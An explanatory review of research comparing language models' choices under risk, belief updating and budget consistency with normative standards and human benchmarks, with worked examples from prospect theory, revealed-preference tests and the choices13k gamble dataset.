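# How rational language models are by default, compared with people: risk, belief updating and probability judgement

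## Rational standards, human benchmarks and a model's default

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are versions that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask them for advice on money and health, and firms let them carry out tasks that involve choices under uncertainty. Psychologists and economists have therefore begun to give these models the short decision problems they have long given to people, such as choosing between two gambles, estimating a probability or revising an opinion when new evidence arrives.

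Researchers can compare a model's answers with a normative standard, which is a rule for what a rational decision maker would choose or believe. They can also compare them with a human benchmark, which is a measure of how people actually behave. A model may match one but not the other, or it may match neither.

### One problem in two versions

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of problems that researchers still use to test language models. In the gain version, you receive 1,000 on top of what you own, then choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. In the loss version, you receive 2,000, then choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

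Adding the opening gift to each option shows that the two versions offer the same choice in different words. The sure option leaves you 1,500 richer in both the gain version (1,000 + 500) and the loss version (2,000 − 500). In both versions, the gamble leaves you either 1,000 or 2,000 richer, with equal chances.

Most people nevertheless switch. In the original experiment, 84% of one group took the sure gain, while 69% of a second group, who saw only the loss version, took the gamble.

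### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Here the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,500, the same as the sure option. Someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent in both versions and could switch without inconsistency. Finding fault with the switch requires a standard other than expected value.

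That standard is usually expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a number for how much the chooser values that outcome:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The theory allows any utility function, as long as a single function fits all of a person's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists if preferences between gambles obey four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). Anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same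 proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence).

A cautious chooser can still maximise expected utility. Suppose u(x) is the square root of x, so that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, and ignore the chooser's other wealth. The sure 1,500 then has a utility of about 38.7 and the gamble about 38.2, so the chooser takes the sure option. A chooser whose utility function curves the other way takes the gamble. But the final amounts are the same in both versions, so any single function ranks the options the same way in both. No utility function over final wealth fits a person who strictly prefers the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other.

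### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is a descriptive model: its purpose is to predict what people choose, with no claim that they ought to. In the later version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and ignore final wealth. A value function converts each gain or loss x into a subjective value:

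v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β control how quickly sensitivity fades. Below 1, the step from 0 to 500 matters more than the step from 500 to 1,000, whether the money is coming or going. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, the number of times more a loss weighs than an equal gain; at 1 there is none. A second function turns the stated probability p of a gain into a decision weight:

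w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls from 1 to the values experiments usually produce, the formula inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. The weighting function for losses has the same form but its own parameter, δ.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ was 2.25, γ was 0.61 and δ was 0.69. With that γ, a 10% chance of a gain has a weight of about 19% and a 90% chance has a weight of about 71%. The students likewise overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones. Their median cash value for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, nearly three times its expected value, and for a 95% chance it was $78. For losses,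 they avoided risk when the chance was small and took it when the chance was large, treating a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $8 and a 95% chance as equal to a sure loss of $84.

These median values reproduce the switch. In the gain version, the sure 500 has a value of about 237 and the gamble about 184, so the sure option is better. In the loss version, the sure loss has a value of about −534 and the gamble about −446, so the gamble is less bad. Loss aversion doesn't contribute to the switch, because λ multiplies both options in the loss version and so doesn't change which is better. Fading sensitivity would produce the switch by itself, and the weighting function strengthens it. Loss aversion matters when one gamble mixes gains and losses. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202.

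The same cancellation causes trouble when researchers fit prospect theory to a language model's choices. They usually add a parameter for decisiveness, which sets how reliably the chooser picks the option with the higher value. Choices are random when it is near zero and never vary when it is very high. If every payoff is a loss, researchers can estimate only the product of loss aversion (λ) and decisiveness. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, fitted one group of people's choices in two ways. The standard formula gave an exponent of 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. A version with separate decisiveness for gains and losses, and no λ, gave 0.87. Both fitted about equally well, so a published λ or exponent is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

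### Bayes' rule and the rules of probability

The standard for beliefs is coherence, which means following the rules of probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that "A and B" can never be more probable than A, since A also covers the cases without B. Coherent judgements can still be inaccurate. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day is coherent but badly wrong.

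Bayes' rule governs the response to evidence. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives (the prior) and P(H|E) for its probability afterwards (the posterior). Then

P(H|E) = P(E|H)·P(H) / [P(E|H)·P(H) + P(E|not H)·P(not H)]

The equation only relates probabilities to one another. A further rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the principle of conditionalization, requires someone who learns E and nothing else to adopt the old P(H|E) as their new probability of H.

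The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) works through an example with American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died that year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen American died is 0.87%. Suppose we then learn that this person was 75 or older. About 57% of those who died were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives a posterior probability of 8.2%. A person who focuses on the 57% and ignores how rare death is in the whole population will guess far too high. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and researchers regularly test language models for it.

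### How one answer earns two scores

Expected utility permits risk aversion and expected value does not, so a cautious answer can be rational in one study and a deviation in another. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with *economicus*, an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. One problem offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so *economicus* takes it, and a model that chooses the sure 3,500 deviates from the standard. But the square-root chooser from above would also take the 3,500, without breaking any axiom.

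*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) used expected utility and Bayes' rule as its standard. The researchers gave Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems to twelve models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and counted a response as rational if the model took the sure option in both versions. The four possible patterns fare as follows.

| Gain version, loss version | By expected value | By expected utility | Label in Bini and colleagues |
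|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, sure | Permitted (a tie) | Permitted, risk-averse | Rational |
| Sure, gamble | Permitted (a tie) | Inconsistent, unless indifferent | Human-like |
| Gamble, gamble | Permitted (a tie) | Permitted, risk-seeking | Other |
| Gamble, sure | Permitted (a tie) | Inconsistent, unless indifferent | Other |

The third row is the odd one because a chooser who gambles both times is consistent, and expected utility theory allows a taste for risk. The scoring adds an assumption that rational choosers are risk-averse. A model that maximised expected value would have no reason to prefer either option, so it could fall in any row, depending on how it broke the tie.

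"Framing" also refers to two different changes. Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems changes the description but keeps the final amounts the same. Ge and colleagues turned gains into losses, so that an 80% chance of winning 5,000 became an 80% chance of losing it, against a sure loss of 3,500. *Economicus* now prefers the sure loss, and their measure of frame consistency gives full marks for switching from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-averse chooser who took the sure amount both times would score zero, though expected utility allows both choices.

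The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility theory justifies less caution over small stakes than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theorem, someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. For small prizes, expected value is therefore close to what a plausible utility function would recommend, and consistent caution is hard to defend. Expected value is a much stricter test when the choice is 5,000 against 3,500. Some economists avoid the issue by testing only whether choices across different budgets are consistent with each other, which requires no view about how much risk a chooser should accept.

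### Three comparisons

A claim that a model is "more rational than people" can rest on three different comparisons.

- **Model against normative standard.** This needs no human data. Its result depends on the standard, as the sure 3,500 shows.
- **Model against matched human sample.** Researchers give people and models the same tasks in the same study. Ge and colleagues recruited 360 participants in the United States through the survey platform Prolific and showed them the same pairs of gambles.
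- **Model against a figure from the literature.** Bini and colleagues ran no human experiment. They labelled an answer human-like if it was wrong by their standard and agreed with the most common human answer in earlier psychology research.

Of these benchmarks, a figure from the literature is the easiest to get and the least precise. It often comes from students tested decades ago, and reducing it to the majority answer discards the 31% who took the sure loss in 1979. Models also learn from the kind of text that contains the famous problems and their explanations, so a model may recognise the question. Ge and colleagues wrote new problems close to the classic ones to reduce that risk. Models may also be asked the questions in a different way than people were. Kahneman and Tversky gave the two versions of their problem to separate groups, whereas Bini and colleagues put both in a single prompt,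 with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. A model that sees both versions has a better chance of matching them up than a person who sees only one.

A matched sample removes most of these doubts, but the choice of problems still matters. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between human choices and those of *economicus*, probably, as they note, because they had picked problems on which people stray furthest from the standard. A model can also be far from the standard without being close to people, so each claim needs its own evidence. The frontier chat models without special training in reasoning correlated below 0.5 with *economicus*, yet no frontier model of any kind correlated above 0.42 with the human sample.

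### What counts as a model's default

Default behaviour is how a model responds when the prompt contains no persona, no instruction to be rational and no human data to imitate. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility, the answers became somewhat more rational and less human-like. Those results therefore show how far a model can be steered, not its default behaviour.

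Even without a persona, the default belongs to a model together with the way a researcher asks. A study has to fix or report at least these things:

- the exact model version and its date;
- the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message, and any persona in it;
- the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each next word; at zero the output is in principle the same every time;
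- whether the model reasons before it answers, either because its training makes it do so or because the prompt asks for written steps (chain-of-thought prompting);
- the number of repeated calls, that is, how many times the researcher sends the same question afresh.

The wording of the answer request and the order of the options also belong on the list. Ge and colleagues used a bare template, a temperature of 1 and ten calls for each condition, and ran every pair in both orders. The order affected the conversational models' answers a good deal, and most models came closer to *economicus* when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for only the letter. Bini and colleagues set the temperature at 0.5, made 100 calls for each question, and asked every time for a choice, a confidence level, an explanation and a label for the type of reasoning. Both studies report a default in the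 sense used here, but the difference in format alone could make their results differ.

With so many free settings, a researcher can also pick a combination that gives flattering results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines this problem in "silicon samples", sets of model answers that stand in for human respondents. Using questionnaire data from 85 people, it checks whether the simulated answers rank the participants correctly, reproduce the spread of scores, and recover the correlation between two scales. A setting could pass one check and fail another, so researchers have good reason to choose the settings before looking at the human data.

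### Why repeated calls are not a sample of people

Bini and colleagues, like many other researchers, treat each call to a model as an individual participant. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a law article, defends this practice. A model reached through a programming interface starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the article concludes that thousands of sessions amount to thousands of independent subjects for randomised trials.

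Since no call affects the next, a researcher can assign two wordings at random and measure quite precisely how the wording changes this model's answers. But repeated calls to one model are not independent in the way that different people are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the calls are draws from one model's distribution of outputs, so treating them as separate participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

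Suppose a model takes the safe option in 90 of 100 calls. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 96%, which is a fair estimate of how often this model takes the safe option with this prompt and temperature. Ten thousand calls would shrink the interval to less than a percentage point either way, but they would not show how many people or other models take the safe option. The researcher also partly controls the spread of the answers, since a lower temperature narrows it.

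Human answers vary because each person's answers are noisy and because people differ from one another. When Tversky and Kahneman gave their students the same gambles in different sessions, the two sets of cash values the students gave correlated at only 0.55 on average. When the chance of a gain was small, most of those students gambled nearly every time, but one gambled in only 16% of choices. Repeated calls to a model produce variation like the noise within one person, as if one student had answered a hundred times, but nothing like the differences between people.

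Simulated respondents built to represent a population can also lose that second kind of variation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared model-generated samples with answers from Singapore in the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. The simulated samples always understated how much people disagreed. On eight questions, including one about violence against other people, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. The samples came closest to the human variance on the question about homosexuality, reproducing about two thirds of it. The survey measured opinions, and the pattern may differ for choices between gambles, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's typical answer as that of a representative agent, a single decision maker who stands for a whole population.

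## Consistency of choices across budgets

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without judging anyone's taste for risk. They give the same person or model many budgets with different prices, and the choices are consistent if a single utility function could have produced them all. Economists call this method revealed preference analysis because it infers what people want from what they choose.

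### What a set of choices reveals

In the version that researchers give to language models, the chooser receives 100 points in each round and divides them between two goods, whose prices change from round to round. If you pick one bundle of goods when you could have afforded another, your choice reveals that you like the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have left you with points to spare, you must like the first strictly better, since you could have bought the second and a little more. If your choices rank x above y and y above z, they also rank x above z, even if you never had to choose between x and z.

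The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) turns this into a test. Write pₜ·x for the cost of bundle x at the prices of round t, and xₜ for the bundle the chooser bought in that round. Buying xₜ ranks it at least as high as xₛ if xₛ was affordable at the time:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

Whenever xₜ ranks at least as high as xₛ, directly or through a chain, the axiom requires that

pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

In words, you must not buy the lower-ranked bundle in a round when the higher-ranked one costs less.

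The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing in both goods accounts for all of them. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, this means that if a chooser passes, no further test of the same choices can show a failure to maximise utility. Many different utility functions may fit those choices, however, so passing does not identify the chooser's goals.

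### A violation and its score

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a two-round example, scaled up here to a budget of 100 points. In round 1, a unit of good A costs half a point and a unit of good B costs one point. The chooser buys 40 units of A and 80 of B. In round 2, the prices swap, and the chooser buys 100 units of A and no B.

| Bundle | Cost in round 1 | Cost in round 2 |
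|---|---|---|
| 40 A and 80 B (bought in round 1) | 100 | 80 |
| 100 A and no B (bought in round 2) | 50 | 100 |

In round 1 the chooser bought the mixed bundle when the all-A bundle would have cost only 50 points, which implies a strict preference for the mixed bundle. In round 2 the chooser bought the all-A bundle when the mixed bundle would have cost only 80 points, which implies the opposite strict preference, and no utility function can represent both.

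Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such a conflict is. Multiply every budget by a fraction e when working out what the chooser could have afforded, and lower e from 1 until the conflict disappears. At e = 0.8 the round 2 budget is 80 points. That is exactly the price of the mixed bundle, so passing it over no longer implies a strict preference. The round 1 comparison would survive until e fell below 0.5, but the conflict needs both comparisons, and breaking one is enough. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. A chooser with no violations scores 1. (Andrews notes a rare exception in the other direction: a chooser can score 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget.)

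Researchers often read a score of 0.8 as a waste of 20% of income. Echenique disputes this with the same example. If the chooser had bought each bundle in the round where it was cheaper, the two would have cost 130 points instead of 200, a saving of 35%. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a narrower reading in terms of cost efficiency, in which a score of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks every purchase above all bundles that were more than 20% cheaper.

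### Rules of thumb that score 1

A chooser can get a perfect consistency score of 1 without weighing the options. Someone who spends 50 points on each good in every round scores 1 whatever the prices, because a person maximizing the product of the two quantities would make the same choices. Someone who always buys equal quantities of both goods also scores 1.

Someone who puts every point on the second good and never looks at the price of the first also satisfies the axiom. That rule can be plainly foolish. For example, the goods might be payments from two accounts, with a coin toss deciding which account pays out. If the first account pays more per point, moving all the points there gives a bigger prize at the same odds. Leaving them in the second account still satisfies the axiom, because the test only detects conflicts between choices, and a utility function that depends almost entirely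 on the second account fits all of these choices.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and 347 people

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time and now several generations old, on budgets of this kind. The model divided budgets between two goods in each of four domains: for risk, payments from two accounts, as in the coin-toss example; for time, money today and money a month later; for social preferences, money for the chooser and money for a randomly matched stranger; and for food, meat and tomatoes.

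Each run consisted of 25 allocations of 100 points. The researchers made 100 runs in each domain at a temperature of zero, for 10,000 allocations in total. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned each to the standard task or one of two altered versions. The table shows average CCEI scores.

| Domain | People, standard task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversed price wording | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11 options |
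|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the standard task, GPT's average consistency score was higher than people's in every domain, and 81 to 95 of its 100 runs in each domain contained no violations. GPT also bought less of a good when its relative price rose, more reliably than people did. This result rules out some mechanical strategies, but not splitting the points evenly, because 50 points buy fewer units of a good when its price rises.

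In two altered versions of the task, GPT's scores fell from above the standard human scores to below them. One version changed the price format from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" and left the budgets as they were. The other replaced the free allocation with a list of 11 options from the same budget line. GPT's scores fell in all four domains in both versions. With the new price format, it hardly responded to prices in the risk and time domains, and in the social domain it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. People's scores also dropped, but by less.

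Chen and colleagues conjecture that, under the price wording, the model may move towards an even split when the task is unfamiliar, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in writing about allocations. This can be only part of the explanation, since a model that split the points evenly in every round would have scored 1. The low scores must come from runs in which the model did not follow a single rule.

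These results also don't quite describe how the model behaves by default, because the prompt gave it the role of "a human decision maker" and told it to pick the solutions it liked most. Changing the role to a man, a woman, a young child, an elderly person or various others made no noticeable difference to the scores, so the persona may have mattered little, but all of these conditions included one.

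### The same test on four later models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks without a persona. They ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 100 times each in each domain. They presented one round at a time and kept the model's earlier answers in the context. The prompt included a worked example, comprehension questions and a payment rule for imaginary money.

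| Model or benchmark | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Range of averages in human studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

How Llama compares with people depends on the human benchmark. Its risk score of 0.953 is well within the range from earlier human studies but significantly below the 0.980 that people scored in 2023.

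Changes of format still mattered, but only for the small models. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 rounds into one prompt, Qwen's risk score fell from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama's social score from 0.968 to 0.756. Both models also scored lower in both domains when they chose from a list of 21 options instead of allocating freely. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 0.994 or above in every format, so they did not show GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness with listed options. Wang and colleagues don't report testing the reversed price wording, which had produced the lowest score of all in 2023.

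They also tried 14 personas, including several occupations, and found no significant change in consistency in any of 112 comparisons. By contrast, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with the axiom. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

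### How much room the test leaves

People average 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard task, so even a perfect model can beat them by only a few hundredths. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from a person, and worked out which was more likely to have come from the human distribution. All four models passed as human at least half the time, which is possible because so many people also score close to 1.

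A chooser is unlikely to pass this test by chance. When Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who allocated their points at random, 99.9% of them violated the axiom. But the test has only two goods and 25 budgets, and more of either creates more chances for choices to conflict. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an older experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied the axiom, and the average CCEI was 0.870. A test of that size would separate a consistent model from people more clearly, and Andrews points out that researchers can collect many more choices from a model than from a person.

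The score is also unstable for individual choosers. It depends only on the single worst conflict, so one careless allocation can lower it. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports a correlation of −0.033, close to zero, between the scores that the same people earned on two sets of choices. Averaging over 100 runs or 100 people reduces this problem, but ranking two individuals by CCEI may mean very little. Echenique shows that the ranking can fail even without careless mistakes. In his example, one imaginary chooser departs from her usual tastes in one round out of ten and another switches tastes every round, yet both score 0.8.

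Consistency in an experiment also does not carry over to ordinary shopping. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the 2023 one, gave 22 budget decisions to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China. They compared the customers' consistency on this task with the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years, and found no correlation. Rules of thumb helped to shape consistency in the experiment, while promotions, seasons and shopping experience affected it in the supermarket. If a person's score on a budget task doesn't predict how consistently that person shops, a model's score is weak evidence about how it would buy things for a user.

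### Consistent choosers with different preferences

A chooser can be perfectly consistent and want things that few people want. Chen and colleagues estimated the preferences behind the 2023 choices with two parameters. The first, α, is the weight on one of the two goods, and 0.5 means equal weights. The second, ρ, controls how strongly the chooser shifts spending towards the cheaper good. With equal weights, their utility functions imply

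spending on A / spending on B = (units of A per point / units of B per point)^(ρ/(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0, the chooser splits the points evenly whatever the prices. As ρ approaches 1, the chooser spends nearly all the points on the cheaper good.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, α lay between 0.501 and 0.512 and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520 in all four domains (risk, delayed payments, money for a stranger, and food). At ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the chooser divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys twice as much of A as of B, two thirds of the points go on A. This rule would account for nearly all of the model's choices, although the estimates don't prove that the model followed it.

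People treated the four domains differently. For time, their ρ was 0.981, so they put almost everything on whichever date paid more per point. In the social domain, they gave their own payment a weight of 0.735, compared with GPT's 0.512. GPT chose more consistently than people in both domains, but predictions based on its choices would have greatly overestimated how evenly the human sample treated strangers. GPT's choices also varied much less between runs than people's choices varied between individuals.

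Later models also differ from one another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a different test, run in June 2026 on twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, all without extended reasoning. Each model saw investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary, and replied with a single letter. All twelve got the top score for preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their preferences among three portfolios were rarely circular (for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models.

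The presentation of the options still affected the answers. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. This is harmless when the options are the same, but in a budget test that always named the goods in the same order, the bias could be mistaken for a preference. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than one of the original two also shifted the odds between those two. Buchanan and Foster found that these shifts changed the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they matter mainly when two options are nearly equal in value.

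All twelve models were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. The researchers scored each portfolio as its expected return minus β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, with both in percent. A larger β means more aversion to risk, and β was 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. A portfolio with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation scores higher than one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation if β is below about 0.0056. By these estimates, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Both models had transitivity scores above 0.95.

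## Choosing between gambles: expected value and what people do

A model can choose consistently between gambles and still choose differently from people. To compare their choices, researchers need many gambles and a record of how many people took each one. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a collection, called choices13k. The researchers gathered 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

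Each problem offered two gambles with stated payoffs and, usually, stated probabilities. Participants chose between the same two gambles several times, and in most problems they saw the results of both gambles after each choice. They received $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of one reward drawn at random from those they had earned. If that reward was a loss, the bonus was zero.

### Three tasks for five models

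In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the first half of 2024, all since replaced: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. They set three tasks using the 9,831 of these problems that showed every probability and gave people feedback.

- **Predict one person's choice.** The model reads about a person facing two gambling machines and names the machine that the person will choose.
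- **Predict the share.** The model estimates what percentage of a group will choose each machine.
- **Choose as "you".** The model makes the choice itself.

Each task had two versions, one in which the model gave only its answer and one in which it first reasoned step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). For the answer-only version of the first and third tasks, Liu and colleagues called the two Llama models and GPT-4-Turbo once for every human participant, and used the proportion of calls that gave each answer as the model's prediction. When the models reasoned first, their answers to 1,000 trial problems never varied between calls, so the researchers asked each problem only once. To save money, they gave Claude only the first task.

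The table shows how strongly the predictions in the first task correlated with which option had the higher expected value and with which option people chose.

| Model | Expected value, answer only | Expected value, with reasoning | People, answer only | People, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
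| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated 0.48 with expected value. When they wrote out their reasoning, all five models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they actually did. GPT-4o's predictions were almost identical to those of the expected-value rule.

The other two tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4o reasoned about the share of people choosing each machine, its estimates correlated 0.85 with expected value and 0.58 with the real shares. When the prompt addressed it as "you" and it reasoned about its own choice, the correlation with expected value was 0.90 in the paper's introduction and 0.93 in its appendix. The correlation with people's choices was again about 0.61.

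Without reasoning, the models followed expected value less closely than people did. GPT-4o's 0.28 is probably too low, because Liu and colleagues called it only once per problem in this condition and a single answer is noisy. To explain GPT-4-Turbo's answer-only predictions, they fitted 18 formulas from psychology and economics to them. The best fit was a mixture of weighting outcomes by their stated probabilities and weighting them all about equally, however likely they were.

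A flat weighting, which counts every outcome equally, can reverse which option looks better. For example, a gamble that pays $25 with 99% probability and $92 with 1% probability is worth $25.67 on average, less than a sure $27. With a flat weighting, the gamble seems to be worth $58.50. The mixture is only the best of the 18 descriptions and still left a good deal of error, so it doesn't prove that the model ignored probabilities in some problems.

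### One gamble worked through

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, illustrate choices13k with this problem: option A pays $27 for sure, and option B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10% probability. Option B has the higher expected value:

0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = 22.50 + 9.20 = $31.70

The expected-value rule therefore predicts that everyone will choose B. Suppose 71% of people do, the share Zhu and colleagues use to illustrate the human data. The rule predicts the majority choice correctly, but a simulation built on it would leave out the 29% who prefer the sure $27.

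The usual measure of such mistakes is the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. Here it is (1 − 0.71)² = 0.084. Someone who knew nothing about gambles and guessed an even split would have a smaller error, (0.5 − 0.71)² = 0.044. An all-or-nothing prediction can therefore have a larger error than an uninformed guess even when it correctly identifies the more popular option.

The same thing seems to have happened across the whole dataset. GPT-4o's predictions with reasoning had a mean squared error of 0.164 against the human shares. Predicting 50% for every problem would have given an error of about 0.05, judging by the published correlations and errors and assuming that the models chose each machine about equally often. Bourgin and colleagues reached 0.040 with a simple linear regression trained on the human choices, and 0.009 with their best neural network. For the two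 Llama models and GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning raised both the correlation with people's choices and the error, because it turned graded predictions into all-or-nothing ones.

### What the correlations measure

The gap between GPT-4o's 0.94 and the human 0.48 may partly reflect how consistent the answers are, so it does not show that people are about half as rational. People are noisy and disagree with one another, while a model that never varies gives a plain yes or no, as the expected-value rule does. How much this matters depends on how the researchers calculated each figure.

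The correlation of 0.61 between GPT-4o and people compares the model's yes-or-no predictions with the percentage of people who chose an option, so it could hardly have reached 1. If those percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that predicted the majority choice in every problem would still have a correlation of only 0.87 with them.

The human figure of 0.48 appears to have a different basis. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, but their table also gives a mean squared error of 0.258 between human choices and the expected-value choice. When two lists of yes-or-no answers are each split about evenly, their correlation is about 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. Here that gives 1 − 2 × 0.258 = 0.484, which almost exactly matches the published figure. The figures would not fit this formula if they were based on the share of people choosing each option.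 So the 0.48 probably describes the majority choice in each problem. If so, the majority went against expected value in about 26% of problems, while GPT-4o's predictions did so in about 3%.

Taking the majority answer removes much of the noise in individual choices. If everyone in a large crowd preferred the gamble with the higher expected value but chose the other one by mistake 29% of the time, the correlation between individual answers and the expected-value rule would be only 0.42. The majority would still choose the better gamble in every problem, so the correlation for majorities would be 1. Carelessness alone would therefore not produce a correlation of 0.48 for majorities in a large crowd.

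In a small group, however, chance can reverse a narrow majority. If each of 16 people has a 55% probability of taking the better gamble, fewer than half of them will take it about a quarter of the time. Some of the 26% must come from chance reversals like this. A share of 71% may mean that everyone wavers, or that 71% of people always gamble and the rest never do.

The people in choices13k also seem to have made noisier choices than most experimental participants. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared them with people who had faced similar problems in a laboratory. The clearest difference was in problems where one gamble dominates the other, giving at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and a better chance of reaching some amounts. No taste for risk can justify choosing the dominated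 gamble. The share choosing the better gamble nearly always lay between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, compared with 62% to 97% in choices13k.

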